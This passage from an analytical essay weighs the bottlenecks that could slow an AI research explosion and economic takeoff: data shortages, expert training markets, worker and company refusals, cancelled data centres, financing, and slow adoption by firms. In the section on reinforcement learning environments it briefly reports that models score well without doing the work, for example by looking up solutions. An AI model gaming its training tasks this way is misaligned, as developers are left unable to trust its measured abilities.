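| Steps take 1.5, 6 and 24 times as long | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

A fixed delay is the more likely pattern when AI has to wait for something outside the data centre, such as recordings of people at work. The steps then get shorter but never fall below two months, which is a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes. If the handicap grows fast enough, as in the last row, progress does not accelerate.

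The growth formula from earlier, g = R^λ / A^β, shows how quickly data problems would have to worsen to stop the acceleration. If they slow research by a constant factor, g is multiplied by a fixed fraction and the condition for acceleration doesn't change. If the slowdown grows in proportion to A^δ, it adds δ to β, so ideas in effect get harder to find more quickly. Suppose AI does all the research and λ is 1. If r is 1.2, acceleration ends once δ reaches 0.17, which means that data problems get about 1.5 times worse with each tenfold gain in efficiency. If r is 1.9, they would have to get three times worse. Forethought's claim therefore doesn't have to be exactly true for acceleration to continue, but at the lower estimate of r a modest departure from it would stop the acceleration.

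For new techniques, the handicap will probably grow at first. AI's early inventions will resemble today's methods, so human writing will still help, but later ones may have little in common with them. The handicap will stop growing for this reason once human writing is no use at all. It might also disappear, since Forethought expects better learning methods to solve the problem permanently.

Data quality is harder to predict. Forethought notes that the effect could even be the reverse of what it expects. If quality gets gradually harder to improve as it nears expert level, past progress already includes that slowdown, and improvement might get easier afterwards. But work could also get harder to check as it moves further beyond human understanding, and longer thinking could bring diminishing gains. Nobody has measured these effects, so the equal handicap is an assumption.

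### Delays before and after an explosion

The argument so far starts at the point when AI can already do AI research about as well as people. Forethought concedes that data problems might significantly delay that point. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few examples of research taste. If skills learned in one kind of exercise continue to transfer poorly to others, companies may need to create training data for most parts of a researcher's job. A reader of the newsletter version adds that taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI may need to learn from about as few examples as people do before any explosion can begin.

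Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks better sample efficiency would not be enough, because much of the necessary data does not exist. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news site Transformer, reports his argument that the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would need months of recordings and their first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to stretch a takeoff over several more years.

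AI research is nevertheless one of the easier fields to learn in this way. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can change a training method, see the result quickly and learn from it. In biology, feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive, because it comes from real experiments. A shortage of data could therefore cause the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

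Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job outside AI research recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience per job. But none of the recordings would show what happened more than four months after a decision. An AI system could learn from them how to draft a contract, but not which clauses lead to a lawsuit three years later. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, which seems more plausible for jobs where mistakes are discovered quickly.

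### How companies make and buy data

Companies already pay for data that the internet lacks. Experts write a request that a user might make, an ideal response, and a detailed list of what makes a response good. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI to replace them, explains that software can test whether a program runs, but there is no objective test for whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. The lists let companies score such work automatically. Mercor, which recruits the experts, says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. In a project called Mercury, OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations.

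Companies also buy simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises by trial and error. Barber and Denain describe this market in Epoch AI's newsletter, drawing on interviews and messages from 18 people in the industry. A developer might build a copy of Airbnb's website and ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its successful attempts.

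Good tasks are difficult to make. The model learns from comparing its attempts at a task, so it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Buyers therefore typically want it to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at first. Models also find ways to score well without doing the work, such as looking up the solution, and developers need many rounds of testing to prevent this.

According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one. A detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000. Simpler website copies cost around $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* explains why companies pay so much for a single task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million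 tokens, one use of the task costs $480 in compute. Five uses cost $2,400, which is more than the price of most tasks. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if buyers accept this argument, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

Companies could afford to spend more on environments. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2026 is about $19 billion. But more money would not remove every limit. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may, for instance, secretly let a language model do the job. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that experts are scarce in some fields, such as attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

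### What people cannot explain

Experts often cannot explain how they do their work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face. A senior lawyer may sense that a deal is going wrong without being able to list the signs. This limit comes from the human mind, but it is not psychological dependence in the sense used here, because the lawyer still couldn't put the knowledge into words if her trust or wishes changed.

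Higher pay buys more examples for a model to learn from, but it does not help experts explain skills they cannot put into words. Recordings capture what an expert does but not why, and Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Lists of criteria for judging the work avoid part of the problem, since people can often recognise good work without knowing how they produce it. AI could also acquire these skills by practising, as AlphaZero did, but only where it can get reliable feedback.

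### Willingness to train a replacement

Many people will teach AI to do their job if the pay is good enough. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job adverts, found that in early December typical rates in law, medicine and finance were $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

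Katya, a writer given a pseudonym in 凤凰网's report, had lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. The idea of training a model to do that work depressed her, but she needed money for a new home. When Mercor offered her a job, she immediately agreed to the contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager soon cancelled it. Her reluctance was psychological, but it did not reduce the supply of data because she needed the pay.

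Such pressure is probably common. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates in a poor job market. If AI puts more people out of work, experts' time may become cheaper and easier to buy. But people who have left a company cannot demonstrate how it works now, and employees with secure jobs have less reason to help.

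### Objections to being recorded

In April 2026, Meta announced a tool that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, because its models needed real examples of people using computers. More than 1,500 people signed a petition by Meta workers against it, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption.

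Later in June, Meta paused the programme after sensitive data from it became visible to the whole company, as Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended in September. The employees' resistance was mainly psychological, since Meta had the technology and access it needed. It was also reasonable, because the exposure showed the data was not safe. Better security might win back some trust, and extra pay might persuade others, but employees who do not want their employer to watch them type might still refuse.

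### Refusals by rights holders and companies

Disputes with rights holders have often been about money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles and licensed them to Amazon in 2025. A writer who objects to AI on principle might refuse any price, but one refusal matters little to a company that can train on millions of other texts.

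Companies can also refuse access to their services. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. Amazon has a commercial interest in controlling how people shop there, so distrust is not its only motive. Developers can partly get around this by building a copy of the site, though a copy lacks the behaviour of real customers.

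A company's private records are harder to replace. They may give the company an advantage, and an AI system trained on them could help its competitors. Forethought thinks AI developers could pay more than the records are worth to their owner, because AI could use them across the whole economy.

Even if nobody fears AI, companies can still fail to agree on a price for their data. In Forethought's example, three companies that make bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of it because it is now the scarce supplier, and the other two share $1 instead of $2. In any division of the $9, at least one company gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out for the $4. All three could gain from a deal, but each has a reason to let the others sell first.

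Forethought considers another kind of deal more promising, in which the AI developer trains a system on one company's data and lets only that company use it. The company keeps its advantage, although AI learns more slowly than it would from pooled records. Trust matters much more in this kind of deal, because the company has to believe that its data won't improve a competitor's system. Offering more money may not reassure a company that doubts this, but an independent check on how the developer uses the data could.

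## Cancelled data centres and the money behind new ones

A county can stop a project worth billions by refusing a permit, whereas one writer's refusal barely affects an AI company. New computing power requires both the consent of local officials and lenders who will pay for a building before anyone knows how much its computers will earn.

### From a loan to a working data centre

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly that much in loans. Investors committed $34.5 billion for AI chips that draw more than a gigawatt of power, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. A gigawatt would supply around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. For each data centre, a developer provides the site, permits and access to power, and manages construction.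 A company created for that project borrows the money, owns the building and rents it to the cloud firm Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic.

Investors arranged much of the money within a few months of the announcement. The chips arrive in batches, so lenders expected to pay out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to figures from the data firm Sightline Climate in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Epoch AI allows another 150 days after the roof is on to fit out the building, install the chips and connect the network.

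Power and permits are less predictable. *$710B Meets Main Street*, a post on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, puts the wait for a transformer at 36 to 48 months. That cannot be true of every site, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Developers can shorten the wait by ordering equipment early, buying a site that already has a power connection or generating their own electricity. Permits have no usual delay, because a county may approve a project within months if it wants the tax revenue, or never if it doesn't want the project.

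These steps overlap, and a site can't open until the slowest one is finished. In February 2026 Sightline warned that up to half of the data centre projects due worldwide that year could be late, and that as much as 11 gigawatts of planned capacity showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis replies that many sites are on schedule, but also reports that one Oracle site has been delayed to 2029.

Capacity has still grown quickly. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the power capacity of the site's computers at 946 megawatts in September. Epoch AI expected the site to have the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by July,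 11 times that of the record holder in September 2024. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten, which implies that computing power per watt at record sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

### Counting cancelled projects

Cunningham and colleagues list local opposition among the barriers that could stop an acceleration in AI. They cite figures from The Economist showing that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years.

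Other counts differ, mainly because they measure different things. The publication Heatmap counts cancellations that followed local opposition and found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* also includes delayed projects. The climate company Relae counts only projects that opposition stopped completely, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

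| Count | Period | Projects | Stated value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | Not given | Cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| The Economist | January–March 2026 | At least 20 | Not given | Cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
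| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. That is fewer than The Economist's earlier count of 20, but the two may define a cancellation differently, so the difference doesn't show that opposition weakened. Data Center Watch's own figures did fall between the first quarter and the second, for which TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the figures. But the first quarter was a record, and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 during that quarter, according to a June report by Fortune (2026).

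One project Fortune followed was a 250-megawatt campus that the developer Natelli proposed in Wake County, North Carolina. Residents objected in 2025. One of them, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media that the utility's customers would pay for infrastructure improvements. Natelli later withdrew the project. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), Relae's third-quarter figures include five such withdrawals, seven formal denials and four projects stopped by zoning bans.

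Opposition doesn't always succeed. Fortune (2026) reported in May that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

Some governments now restrict data centres before a developer has chosen a site. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide data centre moratorium in the United States. It pauses environmental permits for up to a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more while the state writes standards for them, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The law firm Linklaters notes that developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections in the state.

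Local pauses vary more. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one lasting through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials cited a limited water supply. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium although nobody had proposed a data centre there. AI could help officials write an environmental study faster, but they and their voters would still have to accept its conclusions.

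### How much capacity is lost

Epoch AI says worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about $250 billion a quarter. Relae's figure of $64 billion for projects cancelled in one quarter isn't directly comparable, because developers would have spent that money over several years. It is also unclear how much of it would have paid for chips. Anthropic's five data centres required about $11 billion of debt per gigawatt for the buildings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion in total, according to The Information. The cancelled projects could therefore represent anything from about 1.3 to 6 gigawatts.

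Power capacity is a better measure where figures exist. The 25 cancellations Heatmap recorded for 2025 removed at least 4.7 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) forecasts that data centres will require 167 gigawatts by 2030. Five years of cancellations at the 2025 rate would remove about 24 gigawatts, or 14% of that requirement, and twice that rate would remove 28%. Both percentages probably overstate the loss, since developers propose more projects than they expect to build.

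Even a substantial loss of new capacity would delay growth by only weeks or months. If opposition permanently removed 10% of the capacity that companies would otherwise add each quarter, and additions grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach any given level about six weeks late. If it removed 25%, the delay would be just under four months. In both cases additions would still double every nine months. To lower the growth rate itself, opponents would have to block a larger share of projects each year. That could happen, because bigger sites attract more attention and moratoria can close whole counties to new projects at once.

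Some of the lost capacity also reappears elsewhere. Professor Aldrich of Northeastern University says in the university's *Economist Snapshot* that developers who face organised resistance relocate instead of giving up. A developer may also keep pursuing the same site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, redesigned the cooling to use much less water and pursued the site under the county's rules.

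There seems to be no public count of how many cancelled projects move to another site. Uptime Institute finds that most cancellations come before any physical investment, which makes it cheaper to try again. But the new site needs its own power connection, so the delay from moving can be a bigger problem than the expense. Developers may also have fewer places to move to. Heatmap recorded no cancellations in Texas in 2025, but by August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott's order for an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections was in effect.

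There is some evidence of a net slowdown early in the year. In February, *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* (Innis, 2026) reported that construction in major North American markets had fallen for the first time since 2020, because of project delays, while vacancies had reached a record low. Those figures leave out smaller markets, where some of the displaced projects would go.

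### What opponents object to

Most Americans oppose having an AI data centre in their community, according to a poll reported in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. The percentage alone doesn't show whether opponents fear higher bills, dislike the companies or worry about AI.

Bills clearly affect support for data centres. A poll that Uptime Institute cites found that an extra $10 a month would halve it. Water and noise are also material interests, and more trust in the developer would not reduce the noise from cooling systems.

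In Wake County, McAvoy objected both to the cost and to the unfairness of making customers pay it for a private developer. People may resent paying even a dollar a month for that. States are now writing rules about how utilities divide such costs, which offers a way to tell the two motives apart. If data centres paid for all the infrastructure they required and opposition stayed just as strong, higher bills could not have been the main reason.

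Distrust often begins with secrecy. Data Center Watch reports that undisclosed terms, tax incentives and nondisclosure agreements have led to calls for more openness, and that some states now restrict such agreements. Officials who have signed one may be unable to tell residents which company is coming or how much water it will use. Residents are then right to be suspicious, since they cannot check the developer's promises. This part of the opposition depends on psychology, and publishing the terms would reduce it with little money and no new technology. But disclosure could also strengthen opposition if the terms are bad for residents.

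The effect of fear of AI is harder to isolate. People protested against both AI and data centres at New York's City Hall in October, but Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* finds that quality-of-life arguments are the ones that win. Someone worried about AI may talk about noise at a hearing because a zoning board can act on noise. Hearings therefore probably understate how much fear of AI contributes to the opposition. In Michigan, "Stop the Steal" activists and democratic socialists have campaigned together, according to SoftwareSeni, so changing one group's beliefs about AI might not break up the opposition.

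Uko (2026) reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that President Trump has said communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". The remark assumes that opponents misjudge their own interests, and does not address the concern of residents who expect the benefits to go to someone else.

Developers are turning to outreach and community benefit agreements, which promise a town money or facilities in return for hosting a project. It is unclear whether such offers change minds. In a 1993 survey, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site nearby, and about 51% said yes. When the question included an annual payment to each resident, only about 25% agreed, and raising the amount persuaded almost nobody else.

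One explanation is that many residents had seen accepting the store as a civic duty, and the payment turned it into a transaction. Fewer people are likely to feel a duty to host a private company's computers, so payment should do less harm. There seems to be no similar experiment with data centres, but the Swiss result still suggests that developers would do better to remove a specific loss, for example by paying for a new substation, than to offer cash that residents might see as a bribe.

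### What investors believe

AI companies do not yet earn enough to pay for this construction. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Its costs are growing because it is buying computing power for customers it does not yet have. If those costs stopped growing and revenue continued to triple each year, it would break even in about eight months.

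Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains why companies take this risk. They often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. They lose money on idle machines if they buy too much, and lose customers to competitors if they buy too little. Their expectations of demand therefore determine how much gets built, and those expectations can be right. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced its $50 billion plan, and had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

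The terms of Anthropic's chip loan show how much lenders' doubts cost. Broadcom, which benefits when companies deploy these chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Of that debt, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors who lent another $4.5 billion without the promise demanded 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year. Epoch AI notes that this overstates what the promise is worth, because the protected investors are also repaid first.

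Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI companies. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and calculates that meeting demand in 2030 could cost about $7 trillion. Both may be right about different companies, since The Information drew on a panel of executives from smaller cloud firms, which may not have a company like Broadcom or Google to back their loans.

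Those guarantees could be weaker in a crisis than they look now. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might struggle to pay its rent while Broadcom was selling fewer chips and the chips held as collateral were losing value. The largest technology companies also have less spare cash than before. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

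If investors lost confidence, lenders would probably still honour many of the loans they had already agreed to, so new projects would stop first. AI companies that could no longer raise money might move chips from research to serving paying customers, which would slow the research loop before the total supply of chips shrank.

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s followed a similar course. Each new line needed its own act of Parliament to obtain the land, and between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of line. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about 7% of national income, because shareholders had agreed to pay for their shares in instalments and still owed the money. Companies never built about a third of the authorised lines. For comparison, AI data centres,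 hardware and networking accounted for 1.4% of American output in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

If AI investment followed the same pattern, computing capacity would keep growing for a year or two after investors lost confidence, as builders finished the sites that were already funded. Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway in 1850, up from about 2,000 in 1843, and trains ran on many of those lines for over a century. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a long pause in investment would leave much less usable computing capacity.

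## Slow adoption in firms

Investors in these data centres will get their money back only if companies outside the AI industry find AI worth paying for. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, those surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

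### What the survey measured

Three central banks and Macquarie University asked executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In the American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their position and pay them nothing. These precautions guard against impostors, who can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of executives. The executives' forecasts of their own sales have been accurate in the past, but that doesn't show that they can forecast the effects of a new technology.

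The averages are approximate because executives chose from five ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5% as 7.5% and every smaller gain as 2.5%. For the next three years, 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. If productivity rose 20% at the firms expecting a large gain, the average would be about 2.9%, twice the published figure. The results are therefore consistent with a minority of firms changing a great deal.

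It also defines productivity as sales per employee. If AI saves an accountant an hour a day, this measure stays the same until the firm sells more or employs fewer people. An executive could truthfully report no effect even if many of the firm's staff finish their work sooner.

Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases.

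British firms' latest estimate of the productivity gain from AI is still small. In the Bank of England's November report, quoted in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), they put it at about 0.5% over three years. Executives in the same panel had put it below 0.3% the previous winter.

AI use is spreading faster than its measured effects. The share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census figures relayed in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over the six latest surveys, as Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Later figures may be harder to compare because, following an executive order, the Census Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead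 of AI since October 19.

Yotzov and colleagues put adoption among American firms at 78%, more than four times the Census figure for the same period. Unlike the Census question, theirs had no two-week limit and listed several technologies, including robotics and older kinds of machine learning. The two surveys may also have covered different mixes of firms. Both count a firm as a user however little it uses AI, and the executives in the Yotzov survey used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, also describe adoption as widespread but shallow at most firms, and mostly limited to subscriptions.

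### How slow tasks come to dominate growth

Even a firm that uses AI intensively may add little to the wider economy if other necessary work stays slow. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces only hospital visits, each of which requires one unit of paperwork and one unit of care. A worker can do one unit of either in a day, so 50 workers do each and the economy produces 50 visits a day. AI then makes paperwork 100 times faster. One worker can now do all of it, the other 99 provide care, and output rises to 99 visits a day.

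This is Amdahl's limit applied to a whole economy. Making care 10% faster would now add almost 10% to output, far more than any further improvement in paperwork could. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* shows the same limit in an economy that produces essays and buildings.

The table shows how this economy grows if the speed of paperwork doubles every year and care improves by 1% a year. Everyone earns the same wage, so the share of workers in care is also care's share of the cost.

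| Year | Growth in output that year | Care's share of workers and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 66% |
| 3 | 12% | 89% |
| 5 | 4% | 97% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 99.9% |

Paperwork improves as quickly in the tenth year as in the first, but by then so few people do it that the improvement hardly matters. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in 2017 and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" (quoted in The Gradient). They showed that the same effect could prevent explosive growth when AI automates most, but not all, of the work of producing new ideas. Charles Jones returned to the argument in a 2026 review of AI and growth.

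The example assumes that paperwork can never replace care. If people instead always spent half their income on each (an elasticity of substitution of 1), the 100-fold improvement would multiply output by ten. People's tastes partly determine whether they would accept more of what AI does well in place of what it does badly. Some patients would swap a short appointment for a long conversation with an AI system, and others would refuse.

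### Two arguments for a slow takeoff

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that human bottlenecks become more important as AI becomes more productive. Much of the economy consists of government services and subsidised sectors, which Cowen expects to adopt AI slowly or use it badly. By Baumol's reasoning, these sectors will make up a growing share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper.

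Cowen also argues from the O-ring model, in which one weak step can spoil the whole product. The model is named after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Cowen expects people to become the weak step wherever they work with AI, so most of the extra intelligence in a better AI system would be wasted.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would be without AI. The executives forecast a similar gain in productivity, just under half a point a year, but a gain in output only about half as large, because they also expect to employ fewer people. Some of the people they don't employ would presumably find work elsewhere, which the survey does not count. Economists' forecasts vary far more. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise American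 productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years, and another that generative AI alone could add 1.5 points every year, although the two estimates use different measures of productivity.

The O-ring model also implies that firms have a reason to remove people from the process. Suppose a product requires ten steps and fails if any step fails. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, 35% of products work. Raising one step to 99.9% increases that share by about four percentage points. But if AI already does the other nine steps with 99.9% success, replacing the person at the tenth with equally reliable AI adds almost ten points. Firms therefore have more to gain from replacing the remaining person as AI improves. Cowen's argument is strongest where AI cannot do that step, or where a law or a customer requires a person to do it.

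In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. They call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They criticise "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, as well as people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

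Kapoor and colleagues treat finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, because institutions can reform. They mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In both cases the technology works well enough to be useful, but people have decided not to allow it or not to use it. The November essay sets out a position and a research programme, so it has no new data on how long such reforms take.

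They also think the gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks is widening. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If AI has the same weakness in ordinary office work, some of the delay that looks organisational comes from limits in what AI can do.

### The case for speed

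An industry can change even if some of its existing firms do not, because new firms can build their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower competitors. If start-ups twice as productive as established firms employed 5% of an industry's workers, the industry's average productivity would be 5% higher, more than three times the gain that executives expect at their own firms. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover firms that have yet to open. They also note that Americans have been founding businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic, and faster still since early 2025.

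Competition works best where customers can easily switch. A new marketing agency can win clients within weeks, but a new hospital needs licences, buildings and the confidence of insurers, and nobody can start a rival tax office. In most of the sectors where Cowen expects slow adoption, a badly run organisation can survive for decades.

AI agents may also require less reorganisation than earlier machines did. A firm can subscribe to one in an afternoon without first rebuilding its systems, because the agent can read the instructions written for employees and use their software. Baslandze and colleagues find that the typical firm has bought little new equipment for AI, unlike in earlier waves of technology. They also find that measured productivity lags behind the gains executives perceive, probably because extra revenue takes time to arrive.

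### What happened when factories electrified

Electricity is the usual historical comparison, and Cowen notes that it arguably took up to forty years to spread. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1919. The economic historian Paul David examined the reasons in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

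A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. Many owners at first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts, and gained little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them on one floor and switch off those not in use. This usually required a new building, and few engineers knew how to design one.

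American manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, by more than 5% a year. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration from the previous decade.

This history gives some support to the case for fast adoption. Growing industries electrified early because they were building new factories anyway, and new firms might likewise be the first to adopt AI. But the new factories did not displace older ones quickly, because an owner who had already paid for a steam engine could keep running it at a profit. Firms do not have to replace factories to use AI, so this part of the delay should be much shorter.

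Redesigning work around AI is a closer parallel to factory electrification. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft. For example, an insurer might use AI to draft each letter in seconds while every claim still waits for the same four approvals. The insurer would have to experiment to learn which approvals it could drop, and mistakes may take months to show up. AI might help design those experiments, but nobody knows how much that would speed up the process.

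Fear and habit probably explain only a small part of the forty-year delay. Electricity was expensive at first and became much cheaper, and it often made sense to wait for an old factory to wear out.

### Why firms wait

British firms' most common reason for not using AI is that they have not identified a need for it. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) summarises a government survey in which 71% named this barrier and 60% named limited skills. A bricklaying company may be right that it has no need for current AI, and only better AI or robots would change that. Other firms may not know what current systems can do. That barrier is partly psychological and easy to remove, since a demonstration might be enough. The government commissioned the survey in early 2025, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*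 (2026), so some of the answers may be out of date.

Reorganisation takes money and management time even when everyone wants it, and enthusiasm does not give a firm the skills to carry it out. A review of technology adoption by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a study in which about 40% of firms named a lack of management skills as a barrier to AI, and a similar share named the skills of their workforce. *AI Adoption Research* reports that, in the government survey, only a third of the organisations planning to use AI felt ready to implement it.

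Liability gives firms another reason to be careful. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. A firm would still have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes even if its managers trusted the chatbot completely. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in fields where errors can be dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. Insurance and clearer laws could shorten the delay, but public trust in AI influences the lawmakers who write those laws.

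Managers' incentives may differ from the firm's. A manager who introduces AI and fails may miss a promotion, while few people notice the savings missed by a manager who never tries. Managers whose status depends on the size of their team also have little reason to shrink it. DSIT's review lists resistance from both managers and workers among the barriers that firms report. The Gradient gives the example of the London Underground, which still pays its train drivers nearly twice the national median although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades.

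Workers could become more resistant to AI as they learn what their employers intend. American employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, according to Yotzov and colleagues, while American executives expect it to fall by 1.2%. But British firms that plan to employ fewer people expect to make about two thirds of the reduction by hiring less, so much of it would fall on people who are not at the firm to object.

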